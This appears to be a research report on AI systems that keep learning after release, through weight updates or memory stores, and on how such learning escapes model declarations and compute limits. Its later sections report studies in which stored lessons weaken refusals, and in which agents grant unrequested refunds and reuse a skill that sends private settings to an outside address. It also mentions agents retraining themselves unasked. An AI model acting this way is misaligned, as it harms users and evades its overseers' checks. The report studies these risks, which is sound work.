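The main results come from models with three billion weights, trained on 164 billion tokens. As the context grew to 128,000 tokens, the self-updating model maintained its prediction quality relative to full attention, while two rival designs that use less compute fell behind. It also read a context of that length 2.7 times faster than full attention. However, training was 3.4 times slower at the short lengths that take up most of pre-training, and exact recall was poor. When a pass-key was hidden in 128,000 tokens, full attention found it 99% of the time and the self-updating model 6%. The weights keep the gist of a text but lose the details. Nearly all the tests used base models with no post-training and asked for a dozen tokens of output at most, so they are evidence of better reading of long texts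 but not of better performance on long tasks.

The model keeps none of its weight changes after a document ends, and it starts the next one from W_0. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026) notes that separate inputs cannot share the changed weights even when a server processes them at the same time. But the reset is a software instruction that a provider could remove. Tandon and colleagues cite a study in which a robot that kept learning from its camera stream improved far more without resets, which gives developers a reason to remove them.

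Even with the reset, W_0 is an odd thing to declare or test, because it was trained to predict the first thousand tokens and then be replaced. An evaluator whose test conversations were all shorter than that would never test the updated weights.

A model can improve a lot during a task even if it retains none of what it learned once the task ends. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for proving theorems, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad partly through test-time training. Tandon and colleagues explain that for each problem, it generated a series of easier ones and ran reinforcement learning on them. *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Gradient steps encode the model's own reasoning about a problem in its weights, and the adapted model then writes the final solution. A developer could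 truthfully declare that it used no reinforcement learning before release, then sell a product that runs reinforcement learning on every hard question.

### Layers that change at different speeds

*Nested Learning*, by Behrouz and colleagues, mostly from Google, describes a Transformer as changing at two extreme speeds. Attention's record of the context changes with every token, while the MLP weights never change after release. The paper compares this to anterograde amnesia, in which a patient keeps old memories but forms no lasting new ones.

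Their remedy replaces each MLP block with a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. A block with weights θ and interval C stays fixed for C tokens and then takes one step on everything it has just seen:

θ ← θ − η Σ ∇ℓ_t(θ), summed over the last C tokens

For example, if the fast block updates every 500 tokens and the slow block every 8,000, a text of 16,000 tokens would update the fast block 32 times and the slow block twice. If text on a new subject overwrites what the fast block has stored, the slow block still holds some of the old material. Some of that material can also return to the fast block, because pre-training links the blocks' starting values.

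The full design, Hope, adds a memory module that computes its own learning targets and step sizes from the input. The developer of such a model could declare in advance the network that calculates the step size η, but not η itself.

Behrouz and colleagues tested forgetting by having models learn to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. An ordinary model did well enough on each language alone, but its scores dropped sharply when it learned them one after the other. A version with three extra levels of memory learned both in sequence and almost matched the ordinary model's single-language scores. In a separate comparison of models with 1.3 billion weights, all trained from scratch, Hope averaged 58.0% on eight language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4% for a Transformer. Hope was much worse at exact recall, scoring 14.8 against the Transformer's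 61.4 on a test of finding the right line among many similar ones in 16,000 tokens. A hybrid that kept ordinary attention scored 60.8, so the extra levels do not seem to harm recall by themselves.

How long the learning lasts depends on how a developer connects the levels. In one variant, each block returns to its starting values when its context ends. Behrouz and colleagues say that existing test-time training methods lose what they learned when the context ends. Their experiments measure learning over long inputs, up to ten million tokens in one benchmark, and not over weeks of separate sessions.

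They also claim more generally that such models have no clear distinction between training and test time. On this view, pre-training is the slowest level, and release is when someone decides to stop updating it. This seems mathematically right, but a regulator does not have to accept it as a description of industry. Officials can ask for the records left by months of computation in a data centre, but a block that changes every 500 tokens on a customer's text leaves no such records. The claim matters more for future products, because the developer of a five-level model would have to say which levels were still learning.

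### A model that writes its own training data

SEAL, the method in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), changes a model's weights permanently. The paper starts from the finding that simply training a model on a new text teaches it very little. The researchers trained a model with seven billion weights on a short passage, then asked it questions without the passage. It answered 33.5% correctly, compared with 32.7% without that training.

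SEAL trains a model to write its own fine-tuning data. Given a passage, the model writes several "self-edits", in this case lists of things that follow from the passage. If the passage gave the year a bridge opened and the number of years it took to build, a self-edit might include the year work began. For each self-edit, an inner loop fine-tunes a copy of the model on the list, changing only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the fixed ones. An outer RL loop then tests each copy on questions about the passage. It uses the answers only to score the self-edits, and reinforces the one whose copy answers best.

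After two rounds of this on 50 passages each, accuracy rose to 47.0%. Self-edits from the same model without the outer loop gave 39.7%, and self-edits from GPT-4.1, a far larger model, gave 46.3%. When the model learned from 200 passages together, SEAL reached 43.8%, compared with 41.0% without the outer loop. In a second experiment, a model with one billion weights was given visual puzzles with a few examples each, and its self-edits set how the examples were varied and how fast it learned from them. It solved the puzzles 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% without the outer loop and 0% without any weight updates. The test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had chosen because they were known to be solvable with the right settings.

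The learned facts stay in the weights after the session, but when Zweiger and colleagues applied one self-edit after another, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually fell without collapsing. The outer loop is also slow, since testing each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds, and it needs questions with known answers, which are rarely available in ordinary use.

Regulators could ask a developer to declare the outer loop, which runs before release, but not the self-edits the model will write after release. Zweiger and colleagues expect an agent to write a self-edit after each interaction and so develop over time. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up study, defines a self-edit more broadly, as any executable procedure by which a system changes itself to do better at a task, including changes to its scaffold. In both projects, however, the model could only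 choose training data and settings.

Feedback from real users is less clear than a passage with test questions. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) examines which user corrections should outlast the conversation, and for which tasks. Writing every correction into the weights would work badly, because some may apply only to certain tasks and others may not justify a lasting change. A user who asks for shorter emails probably does not want shorter contracts. The paper proposes updates that apply each lesson only where the feedback supports it. Such updates would make a copy's behaviour depend on a growing set of conditions that its developer never chose.

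### What laboratories had released by late 2026

Wilf-Townsend wrote in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that updates itself through everyday use. This was very probably still true in late 2026. In June, Goemans and colleagues described the current generation of models as largely static, and the weight-updating methods that researchers published between August and November were research proposals, not products. Cursor's live retraining produces one shared checkpoint, not copies that learn by themselves. A laboratory could use test-time training without announcing it.

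Some released models already use a technique distantly related to test-time training. Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.8, model series from the Chinese company Alibaba, use a kind of layer called Gated DeltaNet, which keeps a table of numbers that every token modifies, according to *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* Tandon and colleagues explain that designs in this family can be derived as small models that take a learning step at each token. The table resets with each new context, so in practice it behaves like a compressed context window. Still, a rule against models that "learn during use" would need careful wording to avoid covering these models.

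Copies can also change without a built-in method for doing so. Agents given routine maintenance work can retrain and redeploy the model they run on without being instructed to, according to *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 report from the security research firm Irregular.

### One declared model and many running copies

If such methods reach ordinary products, Wilf-Townsend expects "at least as many models as there are users". Test-time training that resets would produce even more short-lived models, since one user with three documents open would have three.

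Lasting personal versions of a model are starting to take less computation to make. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) keeps a compact summary of each user and updates it as new interactions arrive. A separate network, shared by all users, turns the summary into a personal adapter in one pass. The provider never runs training for an individual user, and the computation needed for an update does not grow with the user's history. A company could give each of a million customers different weights, and its only conventional training run would be the one that built the shared network.

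Much of a declaration would remain true if copies of a model kept learning after release. Every copy would still have the same pre-training data, the same training computation and no agentic RL before release. But the copies would come to behave differently, so a regulator who tests one would learn about the others only as far as the design limits how much they can differ. Fixed layers, small adapters and resets all keep copies close to the original.

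Wilf-Townsend's examples show why the remaining differences could matter. A model that passed an audit for help with bioweapons might gradually gain relevant skills at a pharmaceutical company, or a user might unintentionally weaken its safeguards. Control would then move from laboratories with expert staff to people who cannot test what they have changed, and it would be unclear who should file when a copy changes. He acknowledges that the technology may be only better memory. The published experiments are consistent with that so far, because they mostly measure facts, preferences and text prediction. None of the results above measures how long a copy works unaided or how often it acts on its own initiative.

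The number of copies matters for limits on computation too. A model with three billion weights would use roughly 10^15 FLOP to read 128,000 tokens using Tandon and colleagues' method, which passes gradients through only the last quarter of the network. A single copy reading one such document a day would not reach the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP in a human lifetime, but if a million customers each fed in one a day, their copies together would reach it in about ten days.

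## Learning through memory while the weights stay fixed

Online RL and test-time training store their results in the weights, where an inspector could in principle find them. An agent can also improve with its weights unchanged since release, by reusing notes that its scaffold saved from earlier work.

### A fixed model and a changing store

Let w be the fixed weights and M the memory store, which is usually a file or database of text. When request number t arrives with input x_t, the scaffold retrieves a few entries from the store, m_t = R(M_{t−1}, x_t), and the model draws its answer from a distribution that depends on both:

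y_t ~ π_w(· | x_t, m_t)

When the task is over, the scaffold updates the store using the record of what happened, τ_t, and any feedback, f_t:

M_t = U(M_{t−1}, τ_t, f_t)

The update rule U is typically another call to a language model, often the same one, with an instruction to read the record and write down what is worth keeping. No step changes w, so the model file on the thousandth day is identical to the one on the first, even if the answers to the same question have changed a great deal.

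Researchers readily call this learning. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent safety, lists memory and retrieval indexes, along with the policy itself, among the things an agent updates when it learns. *Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026), a benchmark, treats changes to the weights and changes to the "harness", or scaffold, as two ways to reach the same goal.

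Some stores hold only facts, such as which database a team uses. Saving a fact does not require judging how the task went, so f_t can be empty. Other stores hold strategies, skills or code that the system keeps because they worked, and selecting these requires feedback. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) grades evidence along these lines. Answering questions about a chat history someone else supplied shows that a system can remember and use information, but the result comes close to continual learning only when feedback improves the system's later behaviour. The paper also treats real outcomes and user corrections as more reliable than an agent's own reflections, which the agent may later retrieve as if they were facts.

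The distinction between stored facts and stored strategies matters for a tools-only rule because they affect different parts of agency. Stored facts can let a system keep pursuing an unfinished goal in a later session, while stored strategies can help it complete longer tasks without help.

### Remembering facts

Mem0 is a memory layer that developers can attach to an agent. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes how it extracts memories from each step of the interaction and retrieves the most relevant ones before a new step. In the paper's tests, it retrieved ten memories each time.

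Suppose the imaginary completion tool used this kind of memory. On Monday the programmer mentions that the team has moved to a new database and that nobody should touch the folder called "legacy". The extraction step saves these as two short notes. On Tuesday the programmer opens a new session, with an empty context window, and starts writing a script that reads customer records. The retrieval step searches the store for notes related to the code on the screen and adds the one about the database to the prompt, so the tool proposes code for the right database. If the search had ranked that note eleventh, the note would not have been added to the prompt, and the tool would have made the same suggestion as on the day of release.

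Simpler memory designs don't use search. One is a notepad that the model revises at each turn and reads at the start of the next. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both coding agents, automatically compress a conversation as it grows. The simplest design keeps the whole history in the context window for as long as it fits.

### Keeping what worked

*Voyager* (2023) describes an early example of a strategy store, used by an agent that played Minecraft with GPT-4. In the paper's comparison with five earlier systems, Voyager is the only one that learned without any gradient update. *VoyagerVision* (2025) explains how the agent worked. One module chose the next task from the agent's surroundings and inventory, a second wrote JavaScript code to carry it out, and a third checked the result. After a failure, the agent tried again with the checker's comments. After a success, the scaffold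 saved the code in a skill library, where later and larger programs could use it. Voyager therefore set its own tasks and improved at them while its weights stayed fixed.

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from Google Cloud and two universities, describes a memory system for agents that operate websites and fix software. The system stores advice instead of code. Each memory item has a title, a one-sentence description and a short passage of advice. The system works in a five-step loop.

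1. **Retrieve.** An embedding model converts the new task into a list of numbers, a, arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The scaffold compares a with the list b of each earlier task using cosine similarity, a·b/(|a||b|), and takes the items attached to the closest match.
2. **Act.** The scaffold adds those items to the agent's instructions. At each step the agent must first state whether it will use each item.
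3. **Judge.** A call to the same language model reads the record of the attempt and labels it a success or a failure. It has no answer key.
4. **Extract.** Another call writes at most three new items. After a success it explains why the approach worked, and after a failure it writes down how to avoid the mistake. Its instructions tell it to leave out details of particular websites.
5. **Append.** The scaffold adds the new items to the store and deletes nothing.

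In one case, a user asks for the date of their first purchase on a shopping site. Without memory, the agent looks at the "Recent Orders" table and gives the date of the latest purchase. With memory, it retrieves a hint from an earlier task, opens the full order history and finds the right date. In another case, the agent takes 29 steps to buy men's shoes because it cannot find the right filter, but only 10 steps when it has a stored note about filtering by category.

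The main experiment used WebArena, a benchmark of 684 tasks on shopping, administration, coding and forum sites. The tasks arrived one after another, and the memory store began empty. Adding memory raised the success rate from 40.5% to 48.8% with Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 46.7% to 53.9% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 41.7% to 46.3% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average number of steps fell with all three models. Gemini 2.5 Pro fixed 57.4% of 500 real software bugs with memory and 54.0% without it. The extra calls to judge attempts and write notes added about 7% to the tokens used per task, but shorter attempts offset part of that, so the total was about 4% higher than without memory.

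Ouyang and colleagues also let the agent try each task five times and write its notes by comparing the attempts, which raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score further, to 51.8%. Learning from failures helped too. On the shopping tasks, the score was 46.5% with notes from successes alone and 49.7% when notes from failures were added.

The judge agreed with the true outcome only 72.7% of the time on the shopping tasks, so the store must contain a fair amount of advice with the wrong label. This did little harm, as success rates barely changed when Ouyang and colleagues simulated judges with accuracies between 70% and 90%. One likely reason is that the model can ignore a bad note.

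It is less clear how well the lessons transfer to different websites. WebArena's tasks cluster on a few sites, with 187 on the shopping site alone, so a lesson from one task often applies to another. On the 29 tasks that span several sites, Gemini 2.5 Flash's success rate rose from 10.3% to 13.8%, which is one extra task. On Mind2Web, which tests agents on unfamiliar kinds of website, its rate of fully correct tasks rose from 1.0% to 1.6%. The notes improved its accuracy in choosing individual page elements from 35.8% to 40.6%, so some of what it learned carried over, but not enough to finish many tasks.

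A memory store that only grows will eventually become unwieldy, but asking a model to tidy it can destroy its contents. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) documents such a loss in an earlier method that rewrote its whole memory after every task. At step 60 the memory held 18,282 tokens and the agent scored 66.7. At the next step the model compressed the memory to 122 tokens and the agent's score fell to 57.1, below its score of 63.7 with no memory.

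The ACE method keeps a "playbook" of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters that record how often the agent found the entry helpful or harmful. One component attempts the task and marks which entries helped or misled it, a second draws lessons from the attempt, and a third proposes a few additions. Ordinary code then merges the additions into the playbook, so no model rewrites the whole playbook. A later pass removes duplicate entries.

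Zhang and colleagues tested ACE on AppWorld, where agents complete tasks by operating simulated apps such as email and a file system. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open model with 671 billion weights, averaged 42.4 across four scores without memory, 51.9 with the earlier method and 59.5 with ACE. The ACE agent had first built a playbook on practice tasks. Without that practice, learning only during the test, it scored 56.1, nearly 14 points above the model without memory.

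The gains depend on reliable feedback, because an agent that cannot find out whether it was right will save its mistakes as lessons. In AppWorld, code either runs or fails, so the agent can tell what went wrong without an answer key. ACE's online version had neither answers nor execution results in a test of labelling terms in financial documents, and its score fell from 70.7% to 67.3%.

### Reinforcement learning written as text

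Storing lessons can come very close to RL. A common form of RL for language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same problem several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with those of the group:

Â_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

If two of five attempts succeed, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the successes get +1.22 and the failures −0.82. The policy gradient uses these numbers in place of the raw rewards, which makes the better attempts more likely.

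*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2025) keeps the steps of GRPO that come before the gradient update. The model attempts each problem five times, and a reward function scores each attempt. A language model then summarises the attempts, compares them and writes a sentence or two on why some succeeded and others did not. A final call adds that lesson to a library, or uses it to change or delete an old entry. If all five attempts get the same reward, the standard deviation of the rewards is zero and GRPO would learn nothing from them. The text version skips those groups too.

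The main test used 100 mathematics problems and three rounds of learning. DeepSeek-V3.1 with a code interpreter went from 67.9% to 73.3% on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, and from 80.0% to 82.7% on the 2024 contest. On the 2025 contest, lessons the model made up without attempting any problems did not help (67.3%), and lessons from single attempts helped only slightly (69.3%), so comparing attempts within groups contributed to the gain. In a separate experiment with web searches, learning from 100 practice questions raised accuracy from 63.2% to 67.8%.

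Learning took six hours and about $18 of computer time. The model processed about 45 million tokens. Even if all 671 billion weights were used for every token, at two FLOP each, the total would be about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the level at which the MIRI draft would require a report. The loop uses only inference, so a customer without access to the weights can run it through an ordinary paid interface. The developer of the imaginary tool could run it every week on multi-step tasks and still declare "no agentic RL", at least if that phrase refers to changes in weights.

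Cai and colleagues contrast their $18 with the roughly $10,000 that other groups spent on RL for models with 32 billion weights, which ended up scoring lower than DeepSeek-V3.1. That comparison mostly shows that the bigger model was better to begin with. For a small model facing hard mathematics, changing the weights helped much more than the text method did. On the 2025 contest, RL raised a 32-billion-weight model's score from 23.1% to between 33.3% and 59.8%, depending on the RL method, while the text method raised a similar-sized model's score from 19.5% to 25.4%.

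Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) provide the fairest comparison of the two approaches in *GEPA*, because they applied both to the same model. GEPA evolves the instructions in a system's prompt. It runs the current prompt on a small batch of tasks and shows a language model the full record, including messages such as compiler errors. That model proposes a new prompt, which GEPA keeps if it scores better on the batch. To choose which prompt to revise next, GEPA picks at random among those that come first on at least one validation task, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. On four tasks, this method produced an improvement of 12.44 points, compared with 6.05 when always choosing the best prompt so far, because a search that refines only its current best prompt tends to get stuck.

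For a model with eight billion weights, the average score over six tasks rose from 45.2 to 48.9 with GRPO and to 54.9 with GEPA. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task. GEPA used an average of 3,936, most of them for checking candidate prompts rather than for learning.

The advantage makes sense given the credit assignment problem. A final reward does not show which action went wrong, but a compiler error identifies the line, so a model that reads the error can correct the instruction responsible after one attempt.

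GRPO won on the AIME problems, 38.0 to 32.0. This fits the results of Cai and colleagues, in which learning through text does well when a model can already do the task but has not worked out how to approach it, and changing the weights does better when the skill is missing. Also, 24,000 attempts is not many for RL, and Agrawal and colleagues mention projects that used hundreds of thousands. Their experiment shows that learning through text is faster, but not which method would do better with many more attempts.

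### One error, corrected in two ways

Suppose a company's billing code stores prices in whole cents, so that 1999 means $19.99, but the completion tool keeps writing 19.99. As in the earlier example of test-time training, we simplify the tool to a single weight w, and it writes cents with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−w). At release w = −2, so p is 12%. The company's web-shop code uses dollars, so the tool is right there 88% of the time.

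The programmer corrects the error once, and the provider applies a gradient step. The slope of the loss is p − 1 = −0.88, so a step size of 1 moves w to −1.12. The tool now writes cents 25% of the time, so its accuracy is only 25% in the billing code and has fallen from 88% to 75% in the shop code. A step five times as large would raise accuracy to 92% in the billing code but lower it to 8% in the shop code. A real model has billions of weights and can often use the surrounding code to distinguish projects, so the conflict would be milder. But a single correction gives very little evidence about where it applies.

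Suppose instead that the scaffold saves a note that the billing project stores prices in whole cents. Suppose also that having the note in the prompt adds 4 to w for that one answer, so the tool writes cents 88% of the time. If the scaffold retrieves the note nine times out of ten, the overall rate in the billing code is 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 12%, or about 80%. The shop code is unaffected unless the search retrieves the note there by mistake.

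The correction made by the gradient step lasts until later updates overwrite it or the provider replaces the model. The correction in the note lasts until somebody deletes it, and it can outlive the model. Agrawal and colleagues evolved prompts on their eight-billion-weight model and gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company. Its average score rose from 53.0 to 62.0. Prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself raised the score to 65.2. A company that switched suppliers could keep most of what its old system had learned by transferring a text file.

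Weight changes and lessons kept as text also affect other tasks differently. Cai and colleagues report a real case of the shop-code problem. A 32-billion-weight model answered 31.9% of web-search questions, but a version trained with RL for mathematics answered only 18.3%. Lessons kept as text cause no such damage, because the scaffold can load one set for mathematics and another for searching. However, a note helps only where the scaffold retrieves it, whereas a weight change can improve tasks that nobody thought to connect with the original error.

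An inspector who compared the model files from before and after the gradient step would see that they differed, but could not tell from the changed numbers what the tool had learned. If the tool saved a note instead, the model files would stay identical. The lesson would be written in plain English in the memory store, which the inspector would have to request along with the weights. Zhang and colleagues consider readable memory an advantage because an expert can find and delete an outdated or unlawful entry.

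Readable text is not always easy to assess, though. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse to find harmless-looking additions to a prompt that would make a model fail. The prompt it found contained facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and it cut GPT-5 Mini's score on the 2025 AIME from 76% to 10%. An inspector would probably have approved that prompt. A long playbook would be even harder to assess, because its effect depends on how hundreds of entries combine and which ones the scaffold retrieves.

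### Where memory helps little

In most of the studies so far, researchers tested their own methods, but Asawa and colleagues built a benchmark to test other people's. Its tasks come from six fields, including software engineering, disease forecasting and poker. In each task, the agent works through a series of related problems with a hidden regularity that it can discover only by experience. In one task, it answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. It may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it doesn't use. Halfway through, the database changes and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

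A high score on such a test could come from a good model that learns nothing. The researchers therefore ran every system twice on the same problems, once with its accumulated history and once starting fresh each time, and measured the gain:

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

Here r_with and r_without are the average rewards in the two runs, and r_max is the highest possible reward. An agent that scores 0.4 starting fresh and 0.55 with its history, on a task where r_max is 1, has a gain of 25%. That is close to the highest gain achieved. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 25.4% with the whole history in its context window and no memory product.

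Comparing systems built on GPT-5.4 isolates the effect of the memory design. Keeping the full history gained 20.1% and Mem0 gained 20.2%, although the full history earned more reward overall. The notepad gained 7.8%. ACE gained 8.6% and cost $62.80 per run, over three times as much as keeping the full history. On three of the six tasks, including one about adapting to a particular codebase, even the best system did about as well without its history as with it.

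These results do not flatly contradict the gains on AppWorld, because Zhang and colleagues used an older model, different tasks and feedback from running code, and they did not compare ACE with an agent that kept its whole history from one test task to the next. But the benchmark suggests that some published gains come from having any memory at all rather than from how the memory is designed.

Asawa and colleagues attribute the weak results partly to what the stores contained. Agents drew general rules from a few cases, held on to early beliefs after feedback had shown them to be wrong, and kept acting on facts that had expired. Retrieving more can also hurt performance. Ouyang and colleagues' agent completed 49.7% of the shopping tasks when given one relevant past experience, but 44.4% when given four. The extra experiences were less relevant and probably conflicted with one another. A larger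 store therefore does not automatically make a better agent, and an operator who wants the agent to keep improving has to work on what it stores and retrieves.

Keeping the full history avoids both problems only while the history fits in the context window. The benchmark's sequences contain tens of problems, but an agent that works for months will produce far more text than any context window holds. The scaffold must then select or compress the history, and the other designs went wrong at that step.

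The base model also limits how much memory can help. Ouyang and colleagues raised a 12-billion-weight model from 17.1% to 24.1% on the shopping tasks, still well below the 39.0% that Gemini 2.5 Flash scored with no memory. Cai and colleagues infer that their method needs a capable model, because a weaker model's score on web searches fell from 27.5% to 25.5% with it. But that test had 51 questions, so the fall is a single question. The mathematics results are better evidence. Lessons took a 72-billion-weight model from 9.6% to 11.4%, far below DeepSeek-V3.1's starting score. A declared figure for training computation is therefore still a rough guide to the capability of systems with memory, as it is for scaffolds in general.

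Later benchmarks suggest that the difficulty has lasted. In September, *AhaBench* (2026) held a test fixed and varied the experience that preceded it. Frontier models with fixed weights did better on new puzzles after seeing earlier ones solved, but the experience did not replace explicit guidance. In October, *Continual Learning Exam* put agents with frozen models through a fixed series of increasingly difficult tasks and concluded that continual learning is a key challenge for current scaffolds. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) tests the second grade of memory more directly. Its agents write and revise their own skills over five streams of 100 subtasks, and it compares agents that keep their skills with agents that start each subtask afresh. These benchmarks all measure success at tasks, not whether a system with a fuller store takes more initiative.

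### Memory first, weights later

Operators have good reasons to prefer memory even where it helps only modestly. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes scoring a deployed system by the value it delivers minus the costs of computation, retries, human review and failures. It also suggests putting new information into memory first, watching how the system uses it, and moving only what proves stable into the weights, with regression tests around every weight update. The main reason is that an operator can correct or delete a memory item without retraining, whereas a weight update can damage abilities that earlier tests had confirmed. The paper presents this as a design principle and does not test it experimentally.

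The advice to keep the weights fixed and let a system learn through memory is sensible, and an operator worried about losing certification for a tested model file would reach the same conclusion. But a weights-based declaration does not cover what the system learns this way. If every operator followed the advice, systems would pick up customers' procedures and successful strategies for months while their declarations stayed accurate, and the most careful operators would have the least to report.

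Abbas and colleagues would treat the memory store as a governed database, with rules on what the system may write, who may retrieve it, where each entry came from and when it expires. They would have operators report these rules along with the results of deletion and leakage tests. Their chief concern is privacy, since attackers have extracted private data from agents' memories. None of these rules or tests would show whether the entries had made the system more capable or weakened its safeguards, so an operator could pass every test with a store full of strategies for working unattended.

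In the last stage of their scheme, the operator trains the model on the lessons that proved stable. A treaty body could ask for the data used in that training run, but by then the lessons would have been shaping the system's behaviour for as long as it took to prove them stable.

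## How behaviour and autonomy change during use

A tools-only rule depends mostly on whether a system that learns during use starts to act without being asked, refuses less often, or pursues aims nobody gave it. The number of tasks the system solves matters less. Researchers have measured these changes mainly as safety changes, so much of the evidence about autonomy comes from side effects of their experiments.

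### The frozen-copy test

Suppose the completion tool edited files the programmer hadn't mentioned, and did so in 2% of sessions in January and 6% in June. Learning might have caused the rise, but so might a move to larger projects, where edits spread further. To find out, an evaluator can keep a copy of January's system, with its original weights and an empty memory store, and run it on June's sessions. If the frozen copy edits unmentioned files in 5% of them, learning explains one percentage point of the four-point rise.

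Write z_0 for the system's internal state at release, z_t for its state after t sessions, and h(z, x) for the probability that a system in state z misbehaves on task x. The effect of learning is

D = E[h(z_t, x)] − E[h(z_0, x)]

where both averages run over the same tasks. Asawa and colleagues used a similar subtraction for task scores.

The frozen copy also guards against mistaking a new product version for learning. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) tested successive releases from four model families with harmful prompts. The prompts' success rate rose by 8% for GPT models and 10% for Claude models, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. A customer who noticed such a shift might well attribute it to the product's memory when the vendor had replaced the model.

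Long prompts can also change a model's behaviour regardless of their content, so a careful comparison gives the frozen copy filler text of the same length as the updated system's notes.

### Harmless experience and harmful requests

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built agents on seven models with fixed weights, let the agents save lessons from harmless tasks only, and then gave them harmful requests. One of the two memory systems they used was ReasoningBank, which Ouyang and colleagues developed to store written advice.

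On BrowserART, a benchmark of harmful requests to web-browsing agents, GPT-4o carried out 37% of the requests before it had any lessons and 51% afterwards. The rate rose from 17% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 65% to 79% for the small Qwen3-8B. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with longer system instructions, the rates were 38%, 17% and 68%, close to those without lessons, so the content of the lessons caused most of the rise.

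The researchers also read the cases in which memory had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Most of the lessons were general procedures for getting things done, or steps that are harmless in ordinary settings but dangerous in the new setting, such as lighting something in a house. The notes covered how to finish a task but contained almost nothing about when to stop.

In a minority of cases, the notes had only corrected the format of the agent's output, which let it complete a task it had previously failed. This explained 39% of the cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated household. The frozen agent had been safe in these cases because its formatting errors kept it from completing the task, and a safety test at release would have counted it as safe.

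When Zhao and colleagues let the store include refusals of harmful tasks, harmful behaviour rose much less, but the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. The damage appeared early and none of the models recovered, even in runs of more than 800 steps, though these runs are short compared with months of commercial use.

### Misevolution

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) coined "misevolution" for self-improvement that goes wrong in unintended ways. They tested four routes separately: memory, weights, workflow and tools.

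In one experiment, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B initially refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. It then worked through a set of real software bugs three times and summarised its strategies. With those summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of the harmful requests, and its success rate on them rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently raised refusals to 66.9%. The experiment tested only one model and had no control prompt of the same length, but Zhao and colleagues' results make it unlikely that prompt length explains the drop in refusals.

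Another experiment gave seven leading models a history of past cases and customer ratings. In one scenario, refunds had earned good ratings, and the agent offered refunds customers had not requested. Across 40 cases, the models acted against the interests of users or the business 71.8% of the time on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote these histories by hand, so the experiment shows that memories can cause this behaviour but not how often agents accumulate such memories in use.

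A simulation also let the history build up by itself over 100 rounds. The agent behaved well until about round 60, then abruptly got worse. Between rounds 50 and 60, it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The simulation covered only one scenario, with ten test questions at each check, but it suggests that a single rewarded mistake can be enough to make an agent's behaviour worse.

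Changes to the weights caused a slower decline. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks, and every one gave fewer safe answers than before. In a run of 200 training steps, safety fell gradually. A computer-use agent stopped refusing harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. Later safety training raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before it trained on those tasks.

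For the workflow route, the researchers used software that searches for the best way to arrange calls to a fixed model. After 20 rounds of optimising for coding problems, the resulting workflow made three independent attempts and then picked the best one, which looks like ordinary quality control. Refusals of harmful code requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. Probability alone could explain nearly all of this drop. If each attempt refuses 36.3% of the time and the final step always picks an answer over a refusal, the system refuses only when all three attempts do, which is 0.363³, or 4.8% of the time.

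The result on tools is weaker evidence of learning. Agents wrote a tool during a harmless task and reused it in a security-sensitive one. On average across eight models, 65.5% of the second tasks went wrong, 34.5% because the tool itself had a flaw and 31% because the agent used a sound tool unsafely. These figures are not measured against a frozen copy, so part of the total may reflect how often these models write insecure code.

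### Harm that survives into a new session

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, came closest to the full test. Their agents save "skills", which are written procedures for recurring jobs. The researchers gave each agent 21 tasks in sequence and wiped everything between tasks except the skill library, so any change in behaviour had to come through the library. The first 18 tasks alternated between blocks of three malicious tasks and blocks of three related harmless ones. The last three were harmless and ran in a new session. A control agent did the same 21 tasks without saving any skills.

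In one example, a user asks a coding agent to add a script that sends the project's private settings to an outside address, and to save the script as the team's standard. Many tasks later, someone asks only for the standard scripts in a fresh copy of the project. The agent follows its saved skill and sends the settings out again, though the same request is safe without the skill.

Mao and colleagues tested 21 combinations of agent and skill-saving method on 25 series of tasks, all with the same underlying model. All 21 wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session, and 15 caused harm there. The rate of harm depended heavily on the method. EvoSkill caused harm in 25% to 31% of new-session tasks whichever agent used it, while SkillOpt caused none. Agents without skills had harm rates near zero.

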